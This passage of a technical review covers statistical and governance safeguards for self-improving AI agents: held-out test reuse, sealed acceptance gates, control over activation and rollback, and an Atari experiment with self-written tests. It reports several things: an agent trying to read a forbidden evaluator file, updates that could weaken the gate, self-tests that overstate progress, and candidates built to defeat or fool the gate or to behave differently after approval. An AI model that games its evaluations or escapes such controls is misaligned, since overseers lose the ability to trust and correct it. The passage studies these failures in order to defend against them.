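OpenEvolve does not read the source on its own, but nothing prevents it from doing so. AdaEvolve puts the source into the prompt of the component that suggests new directions when progress stalls. EvoX uses it to write guidance for the proposer. CORAL keeps its answer keys in a private directory but copies the grading code into every agent's workspace and invites the agent to read it. This protects the grader from tampering but lets agents see how it scores their work.

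Ai and colleagues then measured the effect of exposing the evaluator's source, using a task that involves writing a filter for noisy signals. They tested CORAL and their own system, EvoTrias, three times each with the source readable and three times each with it hidden. They scored the finished programs on the original test cases, on new cases of the same kind, and on new kinds of signal and noise.

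| System | Source | Original cases | New cases, same kind | New kinds of signal and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Readable | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Hidden | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Readable | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Hidden | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Readable | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Hidden | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

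Access to the source raised the score on the original cases by 0.093 on average. The gain fell to 0.052 on new cases of the same kind and to 0.009 on new kinds of signal and noise, where two of the three configurations did worse with access than without it.

Some of the benefit was real, because the source explains the task and the scoring rule as well as revealing the fixed cases, and understanding the task better can produce a better filter. But the original cases became a less reliable measure. Scores on them overstated performance on new cases of the same kind by 0.045 on average when the source was readable, compared with 0.004 when it was hidden.

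These averages come from one task and three runs per setting, and the researchers have an interest in showing that their system's private evaluator is useful. On a second task, packing circles into a square, access changed the score by less than 1%. That task asks for a single arrangement, which the evaluator scores directly, so there are no other cases on which a program could fail.

Telling an agent not to read the evaluator's source may not be enough. In one EvoTrias run on the circle task, an agent tried to open the evaluator file even though its prompt prohibited it. Software outside the agent blocked the request before it ran.

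### Fresh cases, Thresholdout and the Ladder

The simplest protection, described above, is to freeze the candidate before each query and then draw a new sample. This removes the problem of adaptation but not the other two sources of error. If each round uses a test at the 5% significance level, 99 useless candidates would still produce about five false promotions.

Using fresh cases for every query also requires a large supply of them. A 400-task test run 99 times needs 39,600 tasks, and the total grows in proportion to the number of queries. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2014 that adding independent random noise to each answer can make the total grow roughly with the square root of the number of queries instead. A hundred times as many queries would then need about ten times as many cases, ignoring logarithmic factors.

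*Thresholdout*, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in the 2015 paper, ties the query limit to how often the developer overfits. It uses a practice set that the developer can study freely and a held-out set that only the algorithm can access.

1. The developer submits a system that has already run on the practice set.
2. The algorithm compares the practice score with the held-out score.
3. If the two are close, it confirms this and reveals nothing else about the held-out score.
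4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it releases the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, it stops answering.

The number of questions a developer can ask can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the practice scores differ substantially from the held-out scores only a limited number of times. The calibrated noise comes from *differential privacy*, a method that keeps any single case from having much influence on what an observer sees. It was designed to protect people whose records are in a dataset, but it also prevents a proposer from learning much about individual test cases.

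The same paper describes a simpler related method called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about the held-out set. It relies on counting the possible sequences of answers instead of adding noise. If nearly every answer confirms the developer's result, the few exceptions can occur in only a limited number of patterns, so the full record of answers contains little information.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the *Ladder* (2015) for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and watch a leaderboard. When an entry beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the leading score starts at 60% and the step is one point, the published score can change at most 40 times, even with thousands of entries.

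The Ladder prevents entrants from learning through many tiny score changes. It does not guarantee that each new leader is better than the last. The step must be large compared with chance variation, because on a test of 400 tasks, many entries would pass a one-point step by luck.

### An error budget for every promotion

A gate for a self-improving system needs a stronger guarantee than an accurate leaderboard provides, because each accepted candidate becomes the basis for the next. Sun and colleagues designed REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution) to provide one. At an error level of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a true improvement. The guarantee requires that the test set be independent, as discussed above, and that nothing from it be released except the gate's decisions.

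With one pass/fail comparison per round, the procedure has five steps.

1. The proposer chooses a candidate using development data and the gate's earlier decisions.
2. The gate runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same test cases and sets aside every case on which both pass or both fail. Let n₊ be the number that only the candidate passes, n₋ the number that only the incumbent passes, and M their sum.
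3. It calculates the probability of at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the probability that it wins this many disagreements is no higher than that. This is a *paired sign test*.
4. It promotes the candidate if this probability is no greater than half of the error budget for the round. The other half goes towards calculating a lower confidence limit on the size of the gain.
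5. It tells the proposer only whether it promoted the candidate. For each promotion, it adds the lower limit, if positive, to a running total that the proposer cannot see.

The running total is a cautious estimate of cumulative progress, and auditors can use it without having to trust the rising test scores.

For a total error level α, the budget in round t after q earlier promotions is

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (q + 1)(q + 2) × C(t − 1, q)].

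C(t − 1, q) is the number of ways q promotions could have been distributed over the t − 1 earlier rounds. Each arrangement would have given the proposer different feedback and could have led to a different candidate. For any one arrangement, however, the proposer's choice is fixed without further reference to the test cases, so the sign test is valid. The gate sets aside some of its error budget for every possible arrangement, including those that did not happen. This turns adaptation into a very large repeated-testing problem that can be handled with ordinary probability.

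The other two factors divide the budget across rounds and numbers of promotions. The terms 1/[t(t + 1)] sum to 1 over infinitely many rounds, so the loop can run indefinitely without exceeding the total error level.

With α = 0.05, the budget in round 1 is 0.05 / (2 × 2), or 0.0125. By round 10, after two promotions, there are 36 possible arrangements, and the budget is 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36), or about one in a million.

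The gate becomes stricter, but not by the same factor. For a test of n cases on which the two systems disagree with probability d, the smallest gain that it can reliably detect is approximately

√[2d ln(2/δ) / n].

Suppose there are 2,000 cases and the systems disagree on 10% of them, or 200. In round 1, the candidate would need to win about 123 of those 200, so the smallest detectable gain is about 2.3 points. In round 10, it would need to win about 138, a gain of about 3.8 points. An ordinary 5% test would accept it with 113 wins, a gain of only 1.3 points.

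Submitting more candidates per round further increases the smallest gain the test can detect. With eight per round, that gain would be about 4.5 points in round 10. The developers would therefore do better to compare drafts on development data and submit only the best one. With one candidate per round, increasing the test to 10,000 cases would lower the smallest detectable gain from 3.8 points to 1.7.

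### How much harm reuse does in practice

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting forest type from terrain features. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a prediction program's settings. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused one test set of either 2,000 or 10,000 cases. The experiment compared REUSE with seven other gates, running each 30 times with both test set sizes. A promotion counted as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate cases. The results of five of the gates with 2,000 test cases were as follows.

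| Gate | Final gain on separate cases (points) | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Overstatement on test set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of up to eight | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| Population search ("Elite") | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 | 0.47 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni correction | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

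The population search had the highest rate of false promotions, 20.7%, while REUSE had none. Yet promoting the highest score produced a final system as good as REUSE's. Its false promotions did little lasting damage because larger, real improvements outweighed them. In this experiment, reuse harmed the evidence more than the final system, since about one accepted update in five was worthless and the test scores gave no reliable way to tell which.

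The comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate. With the other methods, the proposer also saw scores from the test set, and only REUSE screened drafts on development data before submitting them. That screening may explain part of REUSE's advantage, especially over the Bonferroni gate. The candidates were also limited to a small menu of settings, which left less room for overfitting than if an agent could rewrite its own code.

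The Bonferroni result complicates the case for counting histories. In theory this gate offers no protection against adaptation, but it made no false promotions with either test size. With 10,000 cases it gained 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19. The experiment therefore shows that correcting for selection and repeated testing matters, but not that adaptation caused additional false promotions.

The observed overstatement was less than half a point, far less than worst-case theory allows. A proposer could have seen up to 1,600 test scores in a run, or more than 17,000 bits of feedback. With that much feedback, the Hoeffding bound does not limit the overstatement at all on a test of 2,000 cases. Similarly, the programs that Ai and colleagues evolved with the source hidden did almost equally well on new cases of the same kind, although the search had received scores from the original cases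 throughout.

Sun and colleagues cite two 2019 papers as evidence that benchmark reuse often causes less overfitting than the worst case: Recht and colleagues' *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* and Roelofs and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They also cite *What Fits (into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, a 2026 paper on AI research agents by Bertran, Roth and Wu.

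Contests on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, provide evidence on the other side. Entrants repeatedly submit models to one test set, and the organisers then evaluate the final entries on a previously unused one. According to the 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues, comparing the two sets of results frequently reveals significant overfitting. This evidence comes from individual contests and discussions among participants, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

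The results are probably mild partly because ordinary developers do not search for weaknesses in a test as the proposers in the proofs do. Their successive models are often similar, so chance affects them in similar ways. A capable agent with access to detailed results could search more aggressively, so past experience with human researchers may be a poor guide. How much worse the overfitting would be is an open question.

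### Retiring a test set

Detailed results are useful because they show what to fix, but a test can no longer serve as an audit once developers use its results this way. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of this. The software it describes replaces names and other personal data with placeholders before a document goes to an outside language model, then restores the original data in the model's answer. Beskorovainyi planned a single held-out test but ended up using seven.

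On the third set, the software left too much personal data visible in English documents. On the fourth, it could not restore a placeholder if the language model had dropped a bracket. On the fifth, it hid some addresses only partly and made errors with Russian names. After each test, Beskorovainyi analysed the failures and changed the software, so that test set became development data.

The sixth set showed that the evaluation method can also fail. The software met all five targets under rules published in advance, but Beskorovainyi later found that it had stored some Russian surnames incorrectly. The check compared each restored name with the stored version, so it could not detect the error. He corrected the software and the check before generating the seventh set.

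For that set, Beskorovainyi published the files, the decision rules and the code under test before running anything. He also committed to stopping after it and publishing the result, whatever it was. The software met every target for detecting personal data but restored only 94.6% of Russian name placeholders, short of the 99% target. Without the stopping rule, the failure could have led to another round of repairs and an eighth set. Repeating that cycle until a set gave a favorable result would again be selection, even if every set were new.

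Fresh sets were easy to make here because a program generated the documents. But the same program produced all seven sets, so the later ones could not be used to test whether the software handles kinds of document that the generator never produces. Beskorovainyi tested no real documents. He also wrote the generator, the software and the benchmark, so he was not an independent evaluator, even though the early publication fixed his choices.

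### When a held-out test counts as an audit

A held-out test audits the update loop only while the analysis accounts for any influence the test's results have had on the candidate. This is clearest when the test is used once. Someone outside the loop draws the cases, the developers freeze the candidate, and the report includes the result whether or not it is favorable. The analysis then requires no statistics beyond the usual margin of error.

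A test can remain an audit over several rounds if it meets stricter conditions:

- The evaluator decides before the first query what feedback to release and how many rounds or promotions the error budget must cover.
- Neither the system nor its developers see individual cases, per-case results or the grader's source while the test is in use.
- The evaluator records every query, including failed attempts and those made by people.
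- The gate demands stronger evidence as decisions accumulate, or uses fresh cases for each decision.
- The published gain comes from separate cases or from a lower limit that accounts for reuse, such as the running total in REUSE, and not from the score that won the promotion.

If somebody breaks one of these conditions, the cases can still serve as development data, and earlier verdicts that did not depend on what leaked remain valid. Later scores alone no longer support a claim of improvement. Many benchmarks show only mild overfitting, so these scores are still useful as rough estimates, but a developer cannot tell from them whether a particular small gain is real.

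The conditions also set a minimum test size. In the round 10 example, confirming a one-point gain would take about 29,000 cases. Developers with only 2,000 would have to test several changes together, hoping the total gain is large enough to detect.

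## Who controls the activation of an update

An audit can meet every condition on cases and queries and still fail to protect users. In the coding-agent example, the audit correctly rejected a candidate that solved 52% of the tasks, but the agent had already been running that candidate for a day. To protect users, an audit must also be *binding*, meaning that no candidate can go into use before passing it.

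Some developers deliberately let an agent judge its own updates. *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that revises its own tools, instructions and other software components during a task, both proposing and judging the changes. When the agent registers a new component, the system checks that the component loads and has the right format, and may then activate it before anyone has tested how well it works. The system also verifies that the agent ran the tests it cites and that they concern the version in use. But the agent chooses the tests, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that valid records cannot make up for poor test cases or an unfair baseline.

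### Five separate powers

The phrase "controls updates" can refer to any of five powers, listed below for the coding agent and its page of instructions.

| Power | Example | May the system hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Draft a new page | Yes |
| Measure | Run tasks and compute scores | On practice tasks, but not in the audit |
| Approve | Decide whether the new page may replace the old one | No |
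| Activate | Load the new page | Only if outside software blocks anything unapproved |
| Roll back | Restore the old page | It may ask, but others must be able to do it without its help |

The system can safely propose updates, because a draft has no effect until something else acts on it. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) has an evaluation service measure each candidate under a fixed protocol and a separate governance authority decide which risks and trade-offs are acceptable. The two can be separate programs or separate teams, provided the logs record which of them did what.

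The update that is activated can differ from the one that was approved, even when nobody intends it. For example, the agent might get approval for a page and then edit one line before loading it, so the approval refers to a different text. A simple remedy is to store a hash of the approved page, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and have the loading software refuse any page with a different hash.

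*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a similar device for individual actions. A control program issues a single-use token for each action it allows, and the components that carry out actions accept nothing else. Soni checked this rule in all 291 reachable states of a simplified model and confirmed that the checker detects holes deliberately added to the model. This evidence comes from the person who built the system and covers only the design. The real software could still contain a path that the model leaves out.

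Replacement also has to happen in one step. If a system starts the new version and then stops the old one, a crash in between leaves both running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to spend 100 units. Two successors that each inherit this permission can spend 200 between them, even if each is harmless on its own.

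In one design, a ledger that the agent cannot edit retires the old version and activates the new one in an indivisible operation. A candidate version's report on itself can count as evidence, but neither that report nor approvals from several certifiers that the candidate controls can activate the candidate. The prototype gave the expected answer for all 32 decisions in its test suite. The design's guarantees cover only actions that pass through its checkpoint, so they would not cover actions an agent took through another route to the outside world.

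### Changes to the gate itself

A gate is software, so an update could change it. If a candidate update lowers the pass mark and is then tested against the lowered mark, it can pass because it weakened the gate. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that developers must track changes to the evaluator and the update procedure as part of the evolving system. Tracking makes such a change visible, but stopping it requires an authority that the change cannot replace, such as the existing gate or a person. If the existing gate tests its replacement, the existing gate also needs protection, which must ultimately come from an authority the system cannot alter.

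Soni limits how often people have to step in by letting the system make its own policy stricter without permission. A person must approve any change that loosens the policy. The system's proposals can contain only policy rules, written in a form that cannot refer to the mechanism that evaluates them. Developers also write the acceptance tests for each new capability before building it, so the system does not choose the standard its proposals must meet.

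A stricter policy can still distort an evaluation. A rule against attempting long tasks makes the coding agent more cautious, but it also raises the agent's success rate unless the audit counts refusals as failures. Some changes, such as replacing one set of test tasks with another, are neither stricter nor looser, and it is safer to treat them like a loosening.

### From candidate to committed version

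Lonkar's scheme, Evidence-Governed Evolution, moves each update through four states.

1. *Candidate.* The agent's proposal is frozen, and nobody may tune it further.
2. *Audit-passed.* The candidate has met the acceptance rule on fresh cases.
3. *Canary.* The candidate runs in limited live use, for example on a small share of requests or with fewer tools.
4. *Committed.* The candidate has met criteria set before the canary began, and becomes the lasting version.

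The acceptance rule has three parts. Let Δ be the difference in expected score between the candidate and the version it is compared with, let G be the smallest gain worth having, and let L be the largest tolerable loss. The developers set G and L for each measure in advance. The candidate passes if

- Δ ≥ G on at least one declared objective, compared with the incumbent;
- Δ ≥ −L on every protected ability, compared with a fixed reference version;
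- it passes every mandatory check, such as limits on permissions, data access and spending.

Suppose the coding agent must gain at least 2 points at fixing bugs and may lose at most 1 point at writing secure code. A candidate that gains 8 points on bugs but loses 3 on security fails, because no gain can make up for a loss beyond the limit. A candidate that gains 8 points on bugs and keeps its security score but gives itself access to the payment system also fails.

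The decision uses cautious lower limits on each difference, calculated much like those in the previous section, so a result can be inconclusive. The incumbent stays in place after either an inconclusive result or a rejection, and the log records which occurred. The number of audits so far determines how strict each audit must be, and this count never restarts after a rejection or a rollback.

During the canary trial, a named authority must be able to stop it under conditions fixed beforehand. The candidate may not modify itself, since the version under observation would then differ from the one that passed the audit. How far to expose the candidate to real use depends on what the agent can do. For an agent that only summarises documents, sending it a share of real requests may be enough. For one that changes records, Lonkar suggests running it in the background without letting it act, or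 having a person approve each action.

The evidence for the scheme comes only from simulation. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates under each of nine conditions, and the rule accepted no harmful update. When the simulated grader overstated gains by 25 points, a simpler rule that trusted the grader accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 series. The full rule corrects for such a grader by comparing it with a more reliable grader on separate cases. However, when those cases were unrepresentative, the full rule accepted a harmful update in every series.

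None of the simulated candidates entered a canary, so the simulation did not test the live stage. The scheme may also be expensive. By Lonkar's conservative formulas, an evaluator would need about 85,000 cases per measure for the first candidate, and 158,000 for the tenth, to be confident of passing a candidate that beats a threshold by ten points. About 80% of those cases are used to check the grader.

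A canary can also give misleading results. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, studied logs from a business-analysis agent with 1,136 real users. They repeatedly split the users at random into two halves and compared them, although both halves had used the same agent. A test that treated every exchange as independent reported at least one false regression in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift the rate in one half.

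A corrected test, which treated each user as one unit, reduced false alarms to 4.5%. Ren and Ahn then inserted artificial faults into one half of the logs. The test detected a rise in failed responses 80% of the time when the rise was 3.2 percentage points, which would nearly double the normal rate of 3.6%. A real canary usually exposes far fewer than half of all users, so it would detect only larger regressions.

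### How tolerated losses add up

Gates usually allow a small loss, because scores vary by chance and few updates improve everything. If each update may score 1 point lower than the version before it, ten accepted updates can lose 10 points in total without breaking the rule. The gate described at the start is looser, since it allows a loss of 5% of the previous score each round. In the worst case, ten rounds could lower the coding agent's score from 60% to about 36%.

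Comparing every candidate with one fixed reference version prevents this. If the reference scores 60% and the tolerated loss is 1 point, every accepted version must have a true score of at least 59%, no matter how many updates came before it. (As with any statistical test, the guarantee has a small chance of failing.)

A reference can become obsolete, and replacing it could restart the decline. Lonkar therefore requires a *bridge test*, in which the new reference must itself stay within a set loss of the old one. Suppose the reference has changed K times, with permitted losses ρ₁ to ρ_K, and let Q be a version's true score on one protected ability. Then for any accepted version A and the original reference A₀,

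Q(A) − Q(A₀) ≥ −(L + ρ₁ + … + ρ_K).

The proof adds the differences between each reference and the next, then the difference between the last reference and the current version. With three changes of reference and a 1-point tolerance at each step, the total loss cannot exceed 4 points. The sum is valid only if the ability being tested, the scoring method and the mix of cases stay the same.

A fixed reference can allow a large loss in a single update. If a protected ability has risen from 70% to 85% since the developers chose the reference, a candidate at 69% still passes, even though it scores 16 points below the incumbent. Developers can guard against this by updating the reference after a large gain, or by limiting how far a candidate may fall below either the reference or the incumbent.

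### When a change must be live to be measured

Evaluators cannot always audit an update before it is activated, because some changes can be tested only while they are running. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study an agent that writes rules for itself after a failure. They note that a trial can measure a rule's effect only if the rule is in force, so they use *provisional activation*, in which a new rule may influence the agent during its trial but persists only if software outside the agent promotes it. The agent cannot edit that software, the evaluator or the record of promotions.

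Where possible, the software replays past sessions with the new rule in force. It uses up to three sessions with the failure and up to two *protected cases*, which are sessions where the agent did well on at least some measures. The rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one session with the failure. No score in any replayed session may fall by 0.05 or more. The new rule can already influence the agent's current work while the result is pending, so a bad rule can do harm before the software rejects it.

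Replay rejected 383 rules. Of these, 211 (55%) fixed the failure that prompted them but made a protected case worse, so a gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted them. The true number of harmful rules was probably higher, because each trial tested at most two protected cases.

When an environment does not allow replay, the software keeps the rule in force and compares the failure rate in the next three sessions with the earlier rate. This test is much weaker because the sessions involve different tasks, and there are no protected cases to reveal damage elsewhere. If there is no earlier record, the software sets the earlier rate to 100%, so one session without the failure is enough for promotion. A useless rule aimed at a failure that occurs in half of all sessions would then pass with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, if the sessions are independent.

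The results fit this concern. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible, the software rejected no rules in four runs. The agent may have written better rules there, but passing a test that rejected nothing is not evidence that it did.

Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. In one run on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the agent's advantage over an unmodified version fell from 0.017 in the first quarter to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have conflicted or competed for the model's attention. A separate check replayed stored cases with all the active rules in force, but it tested for sharp drops in individual cases and missed a small decline spread over many tasks. Across the five runs with this kind of data, the agent's advantage declined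 over time in two and improved in three.

The agent with gated rules scored higher than the unmodified agent in all 16 comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only two. The study did not include an agent that kept every rule it wrote, so the comparisons do not show how much of the benefit came from the gate.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off in timing: adopting a change early uses fresh feedback but relies on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows a broader test but delays the benefit. Provisional activation is a reasonable compromise if the trial has a fixed end, the change lapses unless someone outside the agent renews it, and the agent can do nothing irreversible during the trial.

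### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring an earlier version changes what the system will do next, but leaves in place much of what it has already done:

- *Actions in the world.* Restoring the old instructions does not recall an email, a payment or a deleted file. Developers can sometimes compensate, for example with a refund, and Lonkar recommends identifying the actions that nobody can reverse before the trial begins.
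- *Stored state.* The rejected version may have written notes or changed the format of a database. The old version will then run with memories that it did not create and may not be able to read.
- *Descendants.* Other agents may have copied a skill from the rejected version, or developers may have trained a model on its output. Gong and colleagues point out that removing the source does not remove such effects.
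- *Information about the test.* If the rejected version saw audit results and passed them on, the loop still has that information. Its queries still count.

Rolling back to an earlier version also activates a version, so it needs authorisation too. Otherwise, a system could escape a restriction by returning to a version that predates it. Zhu and Wang treat a restored version as a new one that needs fresh authorisation, even if its code is unchanged. If the agent has used 60 of its 100 units, going back to an earlier version does not restore them.

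### A gate that the candidate can predict

Even with all five powers in the right hands, no automated gate can decide correctly in every case, as Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Their gate is a program that compares a candidate with the incumbent and always finishes with an answer. To be correct, it must accept every candidate that is an improvement and reject every candidate that is not.

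Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent scores 0. The candidate works as follows.

1. It runs the gate on itself to find out whether the gate will accept it.
2. If the answer is "accept", it outputs 0, which makes it no better than the incumbent.
3. If the answer is "reject", it outputs 1, which makes it an improvement.

The gate is wrong either way. The construction requires a program that can refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, shows that such programs exist. This style of proof is called a *diagonal argument*.

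Moser and colleagues show that several natural repairs to the gate fail. If the gate uses random coin tosses and is wrong no more than a third of the time, another program can work through all the possible tosses and take the more likely answer, and that program would be the gate that the proof rules out. If the gate stores a memory of earlier decisions, there is a candidate that defeats it in each state of that memory. If its code is secret, an attacker may be unable to write the defeating candidate, but that candidate still exists, and each decision reveals a little more about how the gate works. The theorem does not cover a person who makes the decision, because a person is not a program guaranteed to stop, but it also does not show that human judgment is any better.

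The result does not rule out useful gates. Either guarantee is easy to provide alone. For example, a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update. A gate that requires a mathematical proof that each update is an improvement is also safe, but it will reject infinitely many real improvements.

Limiting evaluation recovers a weaker version of both guarantees. If the gate runs each candidate for at most T steps and considers a fixed number of candidates, it can check them all. The self-referring candidate no longer works, because running the whole gate takes more than T steps, so a candidate that tries to do so exceeds the time limit and scores 0. The gate is now always right, but only about performance within the time limit.

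Measured performance can rise while real performance falls. Suppose an agent can solve all ten tasks in a set, but too slowly to finish any within the time limit. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update makes it fast enough on one task but unable to do another, so the measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. The agent has lost half its ability, even though the gate correctly approved every update and no candidate tried to deceive it. Occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

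The self-referring candidate is artificial, but a candidate that behaves differently after approval is easy to imagine. It might detect that it is being tested, or that it now has access to real accounts. A canary helps because it shows how the candidate behaves in actual use. But the theorem also applies to a canary that is automatic and ends after a fixed time, because such a canary is another gate.

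### Activation as a question of evidence

For a single audit of a frozen version, control over activation matters for safety but doesn't affect the evidence. If the audit finds that the candidate solves 52% of the tasks, that finding is equally true whether the developers install the candidate, discard it or ignore the result. An outside laboratory can measure a product accurately without any power over its release.

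Activating an update affects the evidence in later rounds if the loop continues. Developers draw new test cases and ideas for changes from the active version's logs, which have the gaps described earlier. Ren and Ahn point out that users for whom an agent silently fails are the first to leave, so evaluators cannot count a missing outcome as a success. The active version is also the incumbent in the next comparison, and a candidate that beats a bad incumbent may still be worse than the version from two rounds earlier. The Atari experiment described below varies control over which state the loop retains, along with other conditions.

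Control of activation also affects whether failed tests are recorded. Suppose an agent tests twenty useless updates at the 5% level and one passes by chance. If the agent can activate updates freely and reports only the tests it likes, outsiders may see one update with one successful test. If no update can run without a numbered entry in a log that the agent cannot edit, outsiders can see the success alongside nineteen failures and recognize that one pass in twenty is the rate expected by chance.

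The log can record failures without controlling activation. Zhang and colleagues, for example, keep failed candidates on file in a system whose agent judges its own changes. But if activation does not depend on the log, an agent or a developer in a hurry can skip the test, and the log will not show that it was skipped.

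## An experiment that varies the controls on a self-rewriting agent

Guo and colleagues varied some of these controls and measured the effect. In their experiment, a language model writes a program that plays an Atari video game and the tests that judge the program, and it may rewrite both over ten rounds. The researchers compare several rules for accepting updates and record how well the accepted programs actually play, without telling the model.

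### The program, the tests and the hidden evaluation

In each round, the model reads the current program, the current tests, the test results and any earlier accept or reject decisions. It then submits new versions of the program and test files. Only this code changes, while the model's weights stay the same.

Each program gets two scores. The *self-score*, from 0 to 1, comes from the agent's own tests and is usually the share of them that the program passes. The *true score* is the average number of points in 30 complete games, six for each of five hidden random seeds. These games include conditions that the agent cannot observe, such as an emulator that sometimes repeats the previous button press. The agent never receives the true score, and that score does not affect which version the loop keeps.

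The setting comes from *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), in which a coding agent with access to real scores and video replays improved programs in this way. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The agent got stuck at 387 points because its program kept returning the ball along the same path in an endless loop. After inspecting a video, the agent changed the program to vary the paddle's position when it hadn't scored for a while, and later versions reached the maximum of 864.

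The best average in the study by Guo and colleagues is 35 points. The gap shows that these programs are weak enough that a single edit can easily double or halve the score. It does not measure the value of seeing real scores, because the two experiments used different models and tools.

### One round of the sealed loop

Guo and colleagues call their method the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. A round has six steps.

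1. The agent submits a candidate program and candidate tests.
2. Software outside the agent checks that the files are valid, and rejects them if they are not.
3. The software runs the agent's tests and logs the self-score, which plays no part in the decision.
4. It runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same hidden games, repeats each game a set number of times, and averages the points.
5. It accepts the candidate unless its average falls below the incumbent's by more than the slack, the allowance δ in the formula given earlier. After a rejection, the old program and the old tests both stay in place.
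6. It tells the agent only "accept" or "reject".

The audit is an ordinary scoring program and uses no second language model. Its games do not overlap with the agent's tests or with the 30 games that produce the true score. The gate reuses its hidden games every round and, unlike REUSE, does not require stronger evidence as decisions accumulate. But ten decisions reveal at most ten bits about the hidden games, and the published results come from the separate set of 30.

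### High self-scores and failing programs

Seven models first worked on five games with no protection, so every valid update took effect. All 35 model-game pairs ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the final programs scored below random play.

| Game | Random play | Human reference | True scores of the seven programs | Below random | Self-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 0.0 to 19.1 | 1 | 0.77 to 1.00 |
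| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 to −16.2 | 6 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| SpaceInvaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 0.0 to 310.0 | 3 | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 to 110.0 | 3 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| MsPacman | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 180.0 to 1,572.3 | 2 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The count of 15 programs below random play needs care because six of them play Pong, where random play scores only 0.3 points above the minimum of −21. Without Pong, 9 of 28 programs fall below random play. None of the 35 programs reaches the human reference.

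The self-scores did not identify the better programs either. In Seaquest, GPT-5.5's program passed all its own tests but scored 0, while the best program, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a self-score of 0.71. In MsPacman, the best program had the lowest self-score of the seven.

A program can pass a test that its paddle moves towards the ball and still lose the game, so a high pass rate can accompany a low game score. To work as a gate, the self-score has to change when the program gets better or worse. In one unprotected Breakout run, which tests this more directly than the table does, the true score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the pass rate stayed near 1.00. The agent could not use the pass rate to choose which version to keep, which is the situation that the total variation limit describes.

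Chen, Zhu and Zheng report two similar cases from their census. In a self-play study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while accuracy on a hidden measure stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the target task.

Guo and colleagues distinguish agents that never find a useful program from those that find one and later overwrite it. A gate can help only the second kind, by preventing the overwriting.

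### Five ways to protect the loop

On Breakout, the researchers compared no protection with five other arms:

- *Stricter tests only.* The agent may strengthen its tests but not weaken them.
- *Trivial baseline.* On a check written by the agent, the candidate must beat a trivial program.
- *Self-test gate.* The agent's own tests decide, but the loop keeps the accepted program and tests when a candidate fails.
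- *Sealed audit.* This is the full SEAL procedure.
- *Revealed audit.* The audit is the same, but the agent also sees the numerical scores after a rejection.

The table gives mean true scores over three runs. The figure after each mean is the half-range, which is half the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Trivial baseline | Self-test gate | Sealed audit | Revealed audit |
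|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
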